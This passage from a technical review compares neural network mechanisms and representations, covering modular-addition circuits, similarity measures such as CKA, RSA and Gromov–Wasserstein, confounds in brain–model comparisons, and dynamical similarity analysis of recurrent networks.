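Only 14 appears in all three sets. Real neurons respond to wider sets, with strengths that fall off gradually, and the network adds their contributions instead of intersecting the sets. McCracken and colleagues prove that a simple neuron in the first layer activates on an approximate coset containing the answer, and that neurons in later layers activate on combinations of such sets.

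They also calculate how many frequencies the method needs. If *m* frequencies are chosen at random and the logits follow the Clock formula, the correct answer beats every other by more than $\Delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$ when

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\Delta)-1}$$

Here *n* is the modulus and $\Delta$ is the required margin per frequency. For a margin of 0.1 per frequency and a probability of 0.9, five frequencies are enough when *n* is 59, and nine when it is 5,900. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of learned frequencies does grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in Clocks, Pizzas and MLPs, including when the modulus isn't prime. The exception is MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, which learn about *n*/2 frequencies, nearly every one available. Adding either another layer or trainable embeddings removes this exception.

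The relabelling that lined up two Clocks with different frequencies also makes single neurons comparable. Feeding 7*x* in place of *x* to a neuron with frequency 17 modulo 59 gives

$$\cos\frac{2\pi\cdot17\cdot7x}{59}=\cos\frac{2\pi x}{59}$$

The neuron now has frequency 1. The relabelling preserves the task because 7*a* + 7*b* = 7(*a* + *b*), and it is reversible because 7 has an inverse modulo 59.

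Relabelling cannot show whether two neurons compute the same thing. McCracken and colleagues fix *b* at 5 and plot neurons from an MLP, a Pizza and a Clock, and the curves look alike after relabelling. An ideal Clock neuron would also trace a single cosine on such a plot, so evidence that the neurons follow the simple model has to come from their responses as both inputs vary.

### Whether a shared shape means a shared computation

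A first-layer disc shows which information about the inputs reaches the ReLU layer in a given frequency group, but not what the network does with it. Two networks can have identical hidden layers and different readouts, as the linear examples showed. The phase rule of Yip and colleagues describes how many networks with constant attention use this information. A similar test in networks with ordinary attention would check whether each neuron's output phase is the sum of its input phases, and whether the resulting integral accounts for the networks' logits.

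Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also propose that all four architectures factor the same map from a torus to a circle. The torus contains every pair of embeddings, and the circle contains the answers. This map is modular addition itself, so any correct network with circular embeddings and logits implements such a map. Sharing it is therefore little evidence that the networks share more than a function. Comparing their mechanisms requires looking at the intermediate steps, where the concatenating MLP keeps the inputs separate and the adding MLP merges them.

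Networks may also develop circular geometry from a common cause that does not determine their intermediate steps. In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) analyse why networks trained on modular addition arrange their answers in a circle, rather than placing every class equally far from every other, as ordinary classifiers are expected to. They find that equal spacing lowers the training error only slightly, whereas a circle needs just two dimensions and reduces the weight decay penalty by much more, a reduction that grows in proportion to the number of classes. If weight decay and the symmetry of the task favour circles, finding circles in two networks is weak evidence that they use the same intermediate steps.

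The two measures from Zhong and colleagues, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, still separate the architectures statistically, but they do not always identify the architecture of a single network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated gradient symmetricity over all 205,379 combinations of inputs and candidate answers, instead of the random samples of 100 that Zhong and colleagues used. The adding and concatenating MLPs fell at opposite extremes, and the two types of transformer overlapped. The discrepancy between the transformers was 0.77 for average gradient symmetricity and 0.21 for distance irrelevance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe the transformers as close in the text, but label the first difference "extremely strong" and the second "strong" in the accompanying table.

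The method adjusts to the spread of the data, so two tight clusters can show a large discrepancy even if their actual values are similar. An adding MLP has a gradient symmetricity of exactly 100 per cent, and Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention Model A scored 99.37 per cent. A large discrepancy between those architectures therefore need not mean that constant-attention networks do something very different from adding embeddings.

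Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the measures only detect whether neurons have different phases for their two inputs. The formula for *G* supports this reading of distance irrelevance, since a wider spread of phase gaps makes the logits depend less on *a* − *b*. But a difference in phases can be a difference in mechanism. Model B's low gradient symmetricity still shows that it does not work from the sum of the embeddings alone. However, gradients also measure responses to changes in the embeddings that no actual number produces.

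The overlap between the two types of transformer does not refute Zhong and colleagues either. They had found a Pizza among networks with ordinary attention and suspected that others used both algorithms at once, so comparing architectures is different from comparing Clocks with Pizzas. A mix of Clocks and Pizzas would also produce overlapping scores. Their account has more difficulty explaining why the Clock's circle is nearly absent from the first layer. There is no known published reply from Zhong and colleagues.

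Part of the disagreement is about the level of description. All four architectures can share an algorithm if it is described as combining approximate cosets at a few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, which programmers can implement with a queue or a linked list, and they allow that "very different pizza or clock circuits" could compute the same features. But if the description specifies how a network handles its two inputs, adding the embeddings and keeping them separate are different procedures. Neither description settles the factual question of how much a transformer with ordinary attention relies on multiplication before its ReLU layer.

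An intervention could test how a network uses its attention. The experimenter would replace each attention weight with its average over all inputs and leave the other weights unchanged. An ideal Clock would then fail, because its attention could no longer multiply the embeddings, while a network that uses the disc would keep most of its accuracy. If errors occurred only on nearly opposite inputs, that would suggest that attention corrects the Pizza's weak cases. The later layers have adapted to varying attention, so the experimenter would also need to check that the errors don't come only from a change in the scale of the activations.

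A more targeted test would replace the two disc coordinates in the first-layer preactivations with their values from another pair of inputs, for every key frequency at once, and leave everything else unchanged. If the answer followed the other pair, the disc would be carrying the sum, but if it stayed with the original pair, the network would be using the smaller components that barely affect CKA. Removing those components while keeping the disc would show for which inputs the answer depends on them. Running the same tests on networks with constant attention would show whether the two types of network respond alike.

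## Image classifiers with matched scores and different internal organisation

Nobody can write down the algorithm an image classifier uses to recognise a digit or a dog, so researchers cannot compare the classifier with an ideal version, as they can for modular addition. They can instead train networks to differ in a chosen way and check whether similarity scores change. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) does this by changing how a digit classifier distributes its computation across neurons.

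### Training neurons to specialise

The classifiers are small convolutional networks trained on MNIST. Two layers slide filters across the image, and a linear layer turns the resulting 800 activations into scores for the ten digits. Bertram and colleagues compare networks at this 800-neuron layer.

Baseline networks learned only to classify. The others also had to reduce a clustering loss, which encourages neurons to specialise by digit. For each batch of images, the training procedure lists a neuron's response to every image and scales the list to unit length, giving a profile $z_i$. It labels the neuron with the digit that excites it most on average. For a neuron *i* and another neuron *p* with the same label, the loss is

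$$-\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}$$

averaged over all such pairs, with τ set to 0.07. It is small when neurons that prefer the same digit respond alike and neurons that prefer different digits do not. A weight λ sets how much this loss counts against classification. The main comparison uses 20 networks with λ = 0 and 20 with λ = 10.

The clustering loss changes the neurons, which is roughly the reverse of what Braun and colleagues did. They changed the geometry of the inputs by reshaping an MNIST network's activations into elephant shapes.

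### Encoding manifolds and the Gromov–Wasserstein distance

RSA and CKA compare the rows of a table of activations that has one row for each input and one column for each neuron. An encoding manifold represents each column as a point, with two neurons close together if they respond similarly to the same inputs. Specialised neurons form separate clusters, while neurons with overlapping preferences form a continuous cloud.

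Bertram and colleagues build the manifold by compressing the neurons' responses into a few dimensions, linking each neuron to its neighbours, and laying the neurons out so that distances follow those links. In recordings from the retina, the method recovers known cell types as clusters. Neurons from the mouse's primary visual cortex, which has no known discrete types, form a continuum.

Comparing two of these clouds is harder than comparing two RDMs. The inputs are the same for both networks, but no neuron in one network has a known partner in the other. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance therefore searches for the matching that best preserves distances within each cloud:

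$$\mathrm{GW}=\sqrt{\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,i',j,j'}\lvert C_{ii'}-D_{jj'}\rvert^2\,\pi_{ij}\,\pi_{i'j'}}$$

Here *C* and *D* contain the distances between neurons within each network, and $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of weight that the matching assigns to the pair of neurons *i* and *j*. The distance between two clouds of the same shape is zero. Bertram and colleagues convert the distance into a similarity by dividing it by the distance to a cloud collapsed into a single point and subtracting the result from 1.

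They describe the measure as sensitive to topology, but it depends on distances. In their tests on simple shapes, it placed a hollow sphere close to a solid ball, although only the sphere encloses a cavity.

A small example shows how rows can agree while columns do not. Two layers of six neurons respond to three digits, and each neuron's activation is 1 for the digits listed and 0 otherwise:

| Neuron | Clustered layer | Continuous layer |
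|---|---|---|
| 1 | digit 1 | digit 1 |
| 2 | digit 1 | digits 1 and 2 |
| 3 | digit 2 | digit 2 |
| 4 | digit 2 | digits 2 and 3 |
| 5 | digit 3 | digit 3 |
| 6 | digit 3 | digits 3 and 1 |

In both layers, the activations for any two digits differ in exactly four neurons, so every squared distance between digits is 4. The layers therefore have identical RDMs, and their CKA and Procrustes similarity are both 1. But the first layer's neurons form three pairs of identical points, while the second layer's neurons form a ring of six distinct points.

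### Similarity scores and other measures

The trained networks showed the same pattern:

| Measure | Baseline | With clustering loss | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 | no |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 | no |
| Procrustes *R*² | 0.950 | 0.941 | no |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 | yes |
| Attribution entropy, 800-neuron layer | 5.919 | 5.756 | yes |
| Attribution overlap between digits, 800-neuron layer | 0.463 | 0.407 | yes |
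| Assortativity, second convolutional layer | 0.277 | 0.501 | yes |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred images | 31.8% | 28.2% | yes |

The first four rows are comparisons with baseline networks. The values in the baseline column are below 1, so they presumably come from comparing baseline networks that started from different random weights. If so, a clustered network is about as similar to a baseline network as two baseline networks are to each other on the three standard scores.

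Bertram and colleagues also varied λ. At λ = 50, accuracy was 98.3 per cent, compared with 98.5 per cent without the loss. Gromov–Wasserstein similarity fell to 0.284, while the standard scores fell far less, RSA to 0.897 and CKA to 0.936.

The difference in robustness is the weakest result. It comes from averaging the three heaviest levels of blur, and is not significant at any one of them. At lighter levels the two groups were almost equal. On clean images, the clustered networks were slightly but significantly less accurate, at 98.3 per cent against 98.6, so the two groups do not compute exactly the same function even there.

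### Whether the circuits differ

Rotating a layer's activations leaves the three standard scores unchanged, but it can turn specialised neurons into neurons with mixed preferences. In the six-neuron example, a rotation and a shift turn one layer into the other. The 800 neurons in the MNIST networks feed directly into a linear readout, which could compensate for such a change. In the Procrustes comparison, the best rotation aligns clustered networks with baseline networks almost as well as it aligns baseline networks with each other, which suggests that a rotation accounts for most of the difference at this layer.

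The two groups may therefore differ at this layer only when compared neuron by neuron, as the original and transformed linear networks do. The computations before this layer could differ more substantially, because changing the earlier weights generally cannot reproduce a rotation of a ReLU layer's output.

The fall in Gromov–Wasserstein similarity mainly confirms that the clustering loss worked, since that loss directly trains the property the measure detects. Evidence about circuits has to come from the attribution and weight measures.

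Bertram and colleagues calculate attribution, an estimate of how much each neuron contributes to a digit's score, by multiplying the neuron's activation by the absolute value of the score's gradient. Entropy measures how widely these contributions are spread. The baseline's entropy is equivalent to an even spread over about 372 neurons, compared with about 316 for the clustered networks. Lower overlap means that different digits depend on more distinct sets of neurons. Both changes are in the direction expected from specialisation, but neither is large.

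At the 800-neuron layer, this calculation comes close to an intervention, although no neuron is actually silenced. The readout is linear, so the gradient is the neuron's output weight. Multiplying it by the activation gives the amount by which the digit's score would change if an experimenter silenced that neuron. But taking the absolute value discards whether the neuron raises or lowers the score, and the calculation does not show how the earlier layers produce the activation.

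Bertram and colleagues link two neurons or channels in the same layer if their weights point in sufficiently similar directions, and assortativity measures how often linked pairs prefer the same digit. They interpret higher assortativity as a sign of class-specific pathways, but it is weaker evidence than their description suggests, because neurons in the same layer of these networks send no signals to one another. A link shows only that two neurons have similar weights. The increase in assortativity was also small in the 800-neuron layer, from 0.077 to 0.086.

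One could test this directly by silencing all the neurons that prefer one digit and counting the errors on every digit. If the clustered networks use separate circuits, the added errors should be more concentrated on the preferred digit than in the baseline. Bertram and colleagues did not run such a test, and they do not claim that an encoding manifold identifies causal circuits. They use "causal" to describe the effect of the training loss on how the neurons are organised.

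They also grant that RSA, CKA and Procrustes were not designed to establish that circuits are equivalent. They present the experiment as proof that the two kinds of measure can disagree in a shallow network with one particular loss. That loss changes the neurons' weights and the sharpness of their preferences together, so the experiment cannot separate the effects. No one has yet validated the Gromov–Wasserstein measure against known circuit differences between systems.

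### Small samples of neurons

In other experiments, Bertram and colleagues compared subsets of neurons with the full population. The populations included recordings from the retina and several areas of mouse cortex, as well as artificial networks for images and video. With a favourable selection method, 5 per cent of the neurons were enough to bring most scores close to their ceiling. For the biological recordings, RSA and CKA stayed near the ceiling even when neurons were selected at random.

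They then drew two samples of about 100 neurons from each population, one spread across the encoding manifold and the other from ten tight clusters. For the retina, the RSA similarity between sample and full population was 0.89 for the spread-out sample and 0.95 for the clustered one. For the primary visual cortex, the values were 0.91 and 0.93. Gromov–Wasserstein similarity was higher for the spread-out samples, as expected, because the researchers had chosen them to cover the manifold.

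In some networks, the two samples scored differently. In a network that predicts activity in mouse visual cortex, CKA was 0.94 for the spread-out sample and 0.85 for the clustered one. In a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the clustered sample scored higher, at 0.96 compared with 0.85. These experiments show that a few neurons can preserve the geometry of a population. They do not compare two independent mechanisms, because each sample is part of the system it is compared with.

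### Different features with the same geometry

Two networks can also match because the features they use happen to vary together in the test images. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which one system responds to the shape of objects and another to their shininess. If objects with similar shapes also have similar surfaces, both systems will place the same objects close together. The paper calls this a second-order confound, meaning that the distances between objects agree, in addition to each feature predicting the category.

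The first demonstration uses points on a plane. One system measures the similarity of two points by the straight-line distance between them, as $\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$. The other uses the cosine of the angle between them at the origin. In the first dataset, the points form two clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1), which are far apart in both distance and angle, and the two systems' tables of pairwise similarities are highly correlated. In the second dataset, the clusters lie around (1, 1) and (8, 8). Their centres are again 9.9 units apart but now lie in the same direction from the origin, and the correlation is low.

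Neither system changed between the two datasets. Dujmović and colleagues call the high score between different systems a "mimic effect" and the score's dependence on the choice of inputs a "modulation effect".

They then produced both effects in VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier, with the ten categories of photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. The experiment had four steps:

1. They trained a network on ordinary photographs and calculated the typical distance between each pair of categories in its last convolutional layer.
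2. They chose one pixel location for each category, so that the distances between locations correlated with the distances between categories at above 0.90.
3. They added a pixel at the appropriate location to every image and trained other networks on the result.
4. They repeated this with locations whose distances were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with those in the first network, using ten sets of locations for each condition.

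The ordinary network was equally accurate with and without the extra pixel. The other networks were perfectly accurate with the pixel and near chance without it. This intervention on the input establishes more firmly than attribution alone could that the networks relied on different features.

On images with the pixel, RSA between the ordinary network and those trained with positively correlated locations was about as high as between two ordinary networks. It was much lower for the other two types of location, although all the pixel-trained networks had learned to classify by a single pixel. On images without the pixel, every pixel-trained network had a low score. A researcher who tested only images with the pixel could therefore reach opposite conclusions about these networks, depending on where the pixels were.

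The design favours a match between categories. The researchers chose the pixel locations to fit the first network, and they calculated RSA on only five images per category, selecting those with the most typical activations. The networks also compute different functions, since they disagree whenever the pixel is missing. Comparing their answers on ordinary photographs would have shown this without examining their internal activations.

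### Comparisons with the brain

Dujmović and colleagues extended the experiment to recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. They took 3,200 images in eight categories that other researchers had shown to macaques, and added a small white patch whose location indicated the category. When the distances between patch locations followed the distances between categories in the macaque data, networks that relied entirely on the patch matched the brain as well as networks trained on natural images did. The score was significantly lower when the patch locations did not follow those distances.

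Their last study used a less contrived arrangement, with human brain data and six categories, such as human faces, animal bodies and artificial objects. They placed the pixels for animate categories close together, away from those for inanimate ones, and put the pixels for faces closer to each other than to those for bodies. This time they did not fit the locations to the brain data. Networks trained with these pixels again matched the human data as well as networks trained on natural images did, while random locations gave lower scores.

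Any feature that follows the hierarchy of categories could therefore produce a similar match. Colour and texture are plausible candidates, since photographs of dogs resemble photographs of cats in many ways besides shape. The researchers call this error of inference probable but acknowledge that their simulations cannot show whether such confounds explain any published score. Their later workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), argues that the confounds likely exist in current datasets. Establishing this would require finding the responsible features and removing them from the images.

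One reply is that a representation consists only of the relations among a system's internal states, so two systems with the same geometry have the same representation by definition, whatever features produced it. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the geometry still changes with the test images, and that this definition leaves out differences psychologists and neuroscientists want to know about, such as whether a visual system uses shape or shininess. Even if the definition is accepted, it doesn't support inferring a shared mechanism from a shared geometry.

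### Shared categories in CKA

A test set with many categories can raise CKA even without an artificial cue. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) argues that CKA combines agreement about categories with agreement about individual images, and that agreement about categories dominates when there are many of them. The argument comes from a 2026 challenge run by Re-Align, a workshop on comparing representations. One track asked entrants to choose 1,000 images on which about 141 vision models would disagree as much as possible.

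The winning entry, Re-Align's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, splits the activations *X* into *M*, which holds the mean activation for each image's category, and *W*, which holds each image's deviation from that mean. After centring, the table of inner products is

$$K_c=H(MM^{\top}+MW^{\top}+WM^{\top}+WW^{\top})H$$

where *H* subtracts the overall mean. With many well-separated categories, the term $MM^{\top}$ dominates. With a single category, *M* has the same row for every image, so centring removes it and only the deviations remain.

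Categories can dominate CKA even when they account for only half of the variance. Suppose two models separate ten equally spaced categories in the same way, and each devotes half of its variance to the nine directions that this requires. The other half reflects differences among images within a category. It is spread evenly over 100 further directions and is uncorrelated between the models. Then

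$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{0.5^2/9}{0.5^2/9+0.5^2/100}\approx0.92$$

Linear regression would explain only 50 per cent of the variance, and the Procrustes similarity would be 0.5. CKA is higher because it squares the variance in each direction, so a few high-variance directions count for more than many low-variance ones. On images from a single category, the same two models would have a CKA of 0.

The winning entrants selected their images from 118 breeds of dog and seven kinds of wild canid. They used 25 models to search for the combination with the lowest CKA, and the final 1,000 images gave a mean CKA of 0.45 across the challenge's models. The entry in 72nd place had a mean of 0.61.

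The comparison between these entries does not isolate the effect of category structure, because the winners also searched for the dog images on which the models differed most. Restricting the images to dogs also leaves some categories in place, contrary to the claim in *Dogs aren't Cars*. Dog breeds are themselves categories in ImageNet, the source of the images, so models that learned to classify ImageNet could still agree about breeds. Scoring the same models on random samples of dog images and of mixed images would give a cleaner estimate.

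Another track of the challenge asked for the 20 models with the highest mean CKA. The winning entry, Re-Align's *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*, treated this as a search for the most closely connected group in a network of models. Small convolutional networks scored higher than vision transformers. *Dogs aren't Cars* suggests that models with little capacity cannot develop idiosyncratic representations, so they rely on the category structure that any competent classifier needs. If so, the highest CKA scores would indicate limited capacity. But small convolutional networks also have similar designs, which could raise their scores too.

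### Choosing what to compare

These experiments do not show how much the choice of test items affects a conclusion when nobody is trying to raise or lower the score. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, measured this with vowels, because phoneticians can determine how vowels should be arranged without using a model. The frequencies of the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract place each vowel on a plane. Khaous and Wisniewski calculated RSA between this arrangement and 27 representations of speech in 15 languages. The median was 0.90 for models trained on speech or audio, 0.85 for simple spectral measurements and 0.50 for untrained networks.

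They then examined how stable the advantage of trained models over spectral measurements was. In English, which has 28 vowel categories in their data, the advantage was 0.0545. Two analysts who each picked five of those categories at random would report advantages that differed by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the advantage itself. Limiting the choice to sets as widely spread as the vowels of real languages removed only about a fifth of this variation. The number of categories had almost no effect on the average result.

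Coarser categories can also make poor representations look closer to good ones, much as category structure can make vision models look alike. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 English categories into 12, every score rose, but the six weakest representations gained 0.12 and the six strongest only 0.03.

The choice of score mattered less. RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked the 27 representations in nearly the same order, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. Rankings also changed little between large sets of vowels, with a correlation of 0.93 between two random sets of 14 categories. With five categories, the correlation fell to 0.54, and to 0.31 after the researchers excluded untrained networks and a vision model. Some instability is unsurprising because five categories provide only ten distances, but several languages have about five vowels.

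These figures describe vowel geometry, and the results on choosing categories come only from English. They concern whether comparing geometry gives the right answer, which is easier than identifying a mechanism. Khaous and Wisniewski repeated one test with images, using a dataset of simple shapes generated from known factors. Researchers often report whichever layer of a network scores best, which gives a deep network more chances to score well than a baseline with one layer. When Khaous and Wisniewski compared layers at the same relative depth, raw pixels matched the known structure better than all three trained vision models.

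## Recurrent networks: geometry compared with dynamics

The networks considered so far process each input in a single pass. A recurrent network takes its input one step at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of activations that it updates at every step from the previous state and the new input:

$$h_t=F(h_{t-1},x_t)$$

Researchers can compare two recurrent networks by the geometry of the states they pass through, using RSA, CKA or Procrustes, or by their dynamics, which are determined by the rule *F* that turns one state into the next. Since a recurrent network computes by applying this rule repeatedly, comparing dynamics looks like a more direct way to compare mechanisms.

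### A one-bit memory

Suppose a network's input is usually zero, with an occasional pulse of +1 or −1, and its output must show the sign of the latest pulse. One neuron is enough:

$$h_t=\tanh(2h_{t-1}+3x_t)$$

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. When the input is zero, the network has fixed points at 0, 0.96 and −0.96, meaning that each of these states leads back to itself. Near a fixed point $h^*$, each step multiplies a small deviation by the slope of the rule, $2(1-h^{*2})$. The slope is 0.17 at ±0.96, so deviations shrink and these points are stable. At 0 the slope is 2, so deviations double and the point is unstable.

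A pulse of +1 that arrives when the state is −0.96 moves it to 0.80. The state then passes through 0.92 and 0.95 and settles at 0.96, where it stays until a pulse of −1 arrives. The mechanism consists of two resting states, a boundary between them at 0, and pulses large enough to push the state across. Under this mechanism, moving the state from −0.96 to −0.1 should have no lasting effect, but moving it to 0.1 should flip the memory.

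An attractor is a set of states that nearby states move toward. It can be a single point, as here, or a line, a ring, or a cycle that the network repeats. In a network with many neurons, a matrix called the Jacobian takes the place of the slope. Its eigenvalues show how much deviations grow or shrink in different directions. At a saddle point, deviations shrink in some directions and grow in others.

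### Fixed points in thousands of networks

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, made the first large comparison of geometry and dynamics. They used four architectures: a plain "vanilla" network and three gated ones (UGRNN, GRU and LSTM), which learn when to keep or overwrite parts of their state. They combined these with two activation functions, ReLU and tanh, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty. Training each of the 96 combinations from 30 random starting points gave 2,880 networks for each of three tasks:

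- Three-bit memory: the network stores the latest pulse on each of three separate channels.
- Sine wave generation: a constant input specifies a frequency, and the network produces a wave of that frequency.
- Context-dependent integration: the network keeps a running total of one of two noisy inputs and ignores the other, as a context signal directs.

The researchers measured geometry with CKA and with SVCCA, which keeps the directions of greatest variance in each network and then finds the linear combinations that correlate best between networks. In all three tasks, networks clustered by architecture and activation function. In the integration task, trained vanilla networks could be more similar to untrained ones than to trained networks with the other activation function.

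To compare dynamics in the memory task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues located each network's fixed points with the pulses switched off. A typical network had eight stable points, one for each combination of three bits, arranged like the corners of a cube, with saddle points between them. They then started each network 100 times near each fixed point and recorded where the state ended up. The resulting graphs of fixed points and the routes between them were very similar across all architectures.

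The task partly explains this agreement. A network that must hold any of eight memories without further input needs at least eight separate sets of states that it doesn't quickly leave. The similar saddle points and routes are better evidence of a common solution, because the task doesn't specify them so directly. The task also doesn't require the resting states to be points, since a network could store a value in the timing, or phase, of an oscillation. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) describes networks trained on one arithmetic task that learned a range of solutions, only some of which used phase.

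The other two tasks gave a more mixed result. In the sine wave task, networks had one fixed point for each frequency, inside the loop that the state followed, and the arrangement of these points didn't vary systematically with architecture or activation function. In the integration task, the fixed points formed an approximate line along which the state could hold a running total. Their arrangement clustered by activation function but not strongly by architecture.

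The integrators also differed in how many directions they used to hold the total. Vanilla networks used one direction with an eigenvalue of 1, which preserves a value from step to step. Gated networks had many eigenvalues near 1 and spread the total over several directions. Maheswaranathan and colleagues regard both as essentially one strategy. The mechanisms differ when described in more detail, since erasing one direction could destroy the whole total in a vanilla network but only part of it in a gated one.

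Their method can compare graphs only if the networks have the same number of fixed points, so they discarded networks whose number differed from the most common one. The discarded networks made up less than 10 per cent of the population in the memory task, but they are the ones most likely to contradict the claim of a common solution.

### How dynamical similarity analysis works

Finding fixed points usually requires access to the network's equations. In *Beyond Geometry*, Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023) proposed dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), a four-step method that needs only recordings of activity and doesn't require researchers to count fixed points.

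1. **Delay embedding.** The current activations are joined with those from several earlier moments to form one long vector. For example, suppose a recording follows a cosine wave that advances 30 degrees per step. A value of 0.5 may come before 0 or 0.87, depending on whether the wave is falling or rising. The previous value resolves the ambiguity, and the next value follows a linear rule:

$$x_{t+1}=1.73\,x_t-x_{t-1}$$

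2. **Reduction.** A singular value decomposition finds the main directions of variation among the long vectors. DSA keeps a chosen number of them, called the rank, and rescales them to equal size.

3. **Linear fit.** A regression finds the matrix *A* that best predicts the next point in these coordinates from the current one. A linear rule can approximate nonlinear dynamics because of a result by the mathematician Bernard Koopman. A nonlinear rule for states corresponds to a linear rule for measurements of those states, called the Koopman operator, although an exact description may need infinitely many measurements. The delayed values serve as a finite set.

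4. **Comparison.** DSA searches for the orthogonal matrix *C* that brings the two fitted matrices closest together:

$$d(A_x,A_y)=\min_{C}\lVert A_x-CA_yC^{-1}\rVert_F$$

DSA rotates a network's fitted rule, whereas the Procrustes score rotates a cloud of points. The product $CA_yC^{-1}$ converts a state into the second network's coordinates, applies that network's rule and converts the result back. A distance of zero means the fitted rules are identical apart from a rotation or reflection. Ostrow and colleagues also use a version that measures an angle between the matrices, from 0 to π.

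The target of the method is topological conjugacy. Two systems *f* and *g* are conjugate if there is a continuous, reversible relabelling φ of states such that

$$g(\varphi(x))=\varphi(f(x))$$

Relabelling the states and then taking a step gives the same result as taking a step and then relabelling. If we record the cube of the one-bit memory's activation instead of the activation, the resting states move from ±0.96 to ±0.88 and the distances between states change, but every step in one description corresponds exactly to a step in the other.

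### Tests that separate geometry from dynamics

Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on systems whose dynamics they had independent reasons to call the same or different:

| Systems | Dynamics | Procrustes | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 networks trained on the three-bit memory | same | separates architectures | distances close to zero |
| Three kinds of noisy decision network | different | cannot separate them | separates them almost perfectly |
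| Ring attractor, smoothly deformed | same | distance grows | distance stays between 0.05 and 0.12 |
| Ring attractor, cut into a line | different | does not pick out the change | distance jumps to almost π/2 |

The first test relies on Maheswaranathan and colleagues for its claim that the dynamics are the same, so it also fails to account for inputs. The decision networks provide a more independent test. They accumulate evidence in three ways: one has two stable points, one has a line attractor, and one has a single stable point that its state leaks back towards. Other researchers had designed the inputs so that the average path through state space was the same in all three.

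A one-neuron example shows how this can happen. One network keeps its whole state from step to step and receives no input, while another keeps half of its state and receives an input of 0.5 at every step. If both start at 1, both stay at 1. A disturbance of 0.2 persists in the first network, but in the leaky one it falls to 0.1 and then 0.05. Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances*, give the general form. The average state of a linear network follows

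$$m(t)=A\,m(t-1)+b(t)$$

where *b* is the input, so a change in the input can hide a change in the recurrent weights *A*. Noise supplies many small disturbances, and DSA can use the way they grow or fade to tell the networks apart.

Procrustes therefore fails this test largely because of averaging. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues show that a geometric measure can also separate such systems if it compares the noise around the average path. Adjusting the noise as well as the input can still make the systems' noise correlations match at each moment, so they propose a distance that also includes correlations across time. This distance distinguished three systems with the same averages and moment-by-moment correlations. DSA did too, but only with well-chosen settings for the number of delays and the rank. They also found that DSA does not separate systems that differ in noise level.

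The ring test shows that DSA responds to topology only approximately. The ring is complete only when its last gap closes, but Ostrow and colleagues saw the DSA distance jump when the closing parameter was about 0.9 of the way to closure. They attribute the early jump to noise.

### Inputs, speed and compound tasks

DSA fits a rule for how activity evolves by itself, so it can mistake a difference in input for a difference in dynamics. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, address this problem by separating recurrent from externally driven dynamics. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026), which applies the method to networks with fixed recurrent weights, gives the fitted model as

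$$V(t+\delta t)=A\,V(t)+B\,s(t)$$

where *V* is the hidden state, *s* is the input and *B* describes how the input enters. The comparison uses each system's controllability matrix, which lists the effect of an input immediately and after each later step (*B*, *AB*, *A*²*B* and so on). The resulting distance has one part for the internal dynamics and another for the way inputs enter.

*Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) introduces fastDSA, a version of DSA that sets the rank automatically, using a threshold from random matrix theory that separates signal from noise. It also offers three faster ways to search for the best rotation. Two became unreliable as the matrices grew, so the researchers recommend the third, the Landing algorithm. The fast versions agreed with DSA on the ring tests. The size of the speed-up is unclear, because the paper reports a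 factor of about 15 for the deformed ring in its results and at least 150 in its discussion. Users still have to choose the delays, and the threshold can set the rank too high when there is very little noise.

These changes make the same comparison require less computation without altering what it measures. *Dynamical Similarity Analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) used compound tasks to test whether DSA detects dynamics that a network needs for its task. In one such task, a network compares two signals, remembers the result through a delay, and then chooses the weaker signal instead of the stronger one. Driscoll and colleagues had already found that networks solve such tasks by combining the dynamics they use for the parts.

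Guilhot and colleagues used networks trained freely on the compound task as the reference. They trained other networks on some or all of its parts, then froze everything except the input weights and trained them on the compound task. The earlier findings predict that untrained networks will be least similar to the reference, networks trained on some parts more similar, and networks trained on all the parts most similar. With 72 networks per group, DSA gave this order, but CKA and Procrustes did not. But DSA could not detect gradual differences among networks that shared only some of their training tasks.

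The researchers also asked whether networks with similar dynamics performed similarly. Of the three measures, only DSA showed the expected relationship, and it explained just 12 per cent of the variation in accuracy differences. Accuracy is also a poor proxy for mechanism, as the Clock and Pizza algorithms illustrate. The ordering of the training groups is better evidence because it rests on an earlier analysis of the networks' fixed points.

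The same study found that after ordinary training, the hidden-state dynamics of Mamba, a newer type of recurrent model, looked much like those of untrained models. Guilhot and colleagues suggest that Mamba's initial dynamics are already rich enough for these simple tasks, so most of the learning happens in the layers that read the state. They describe this as exploratory. If they are right, the trained and untrained models have similar dynamics but compute different functions.

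### The critique from conjugacy

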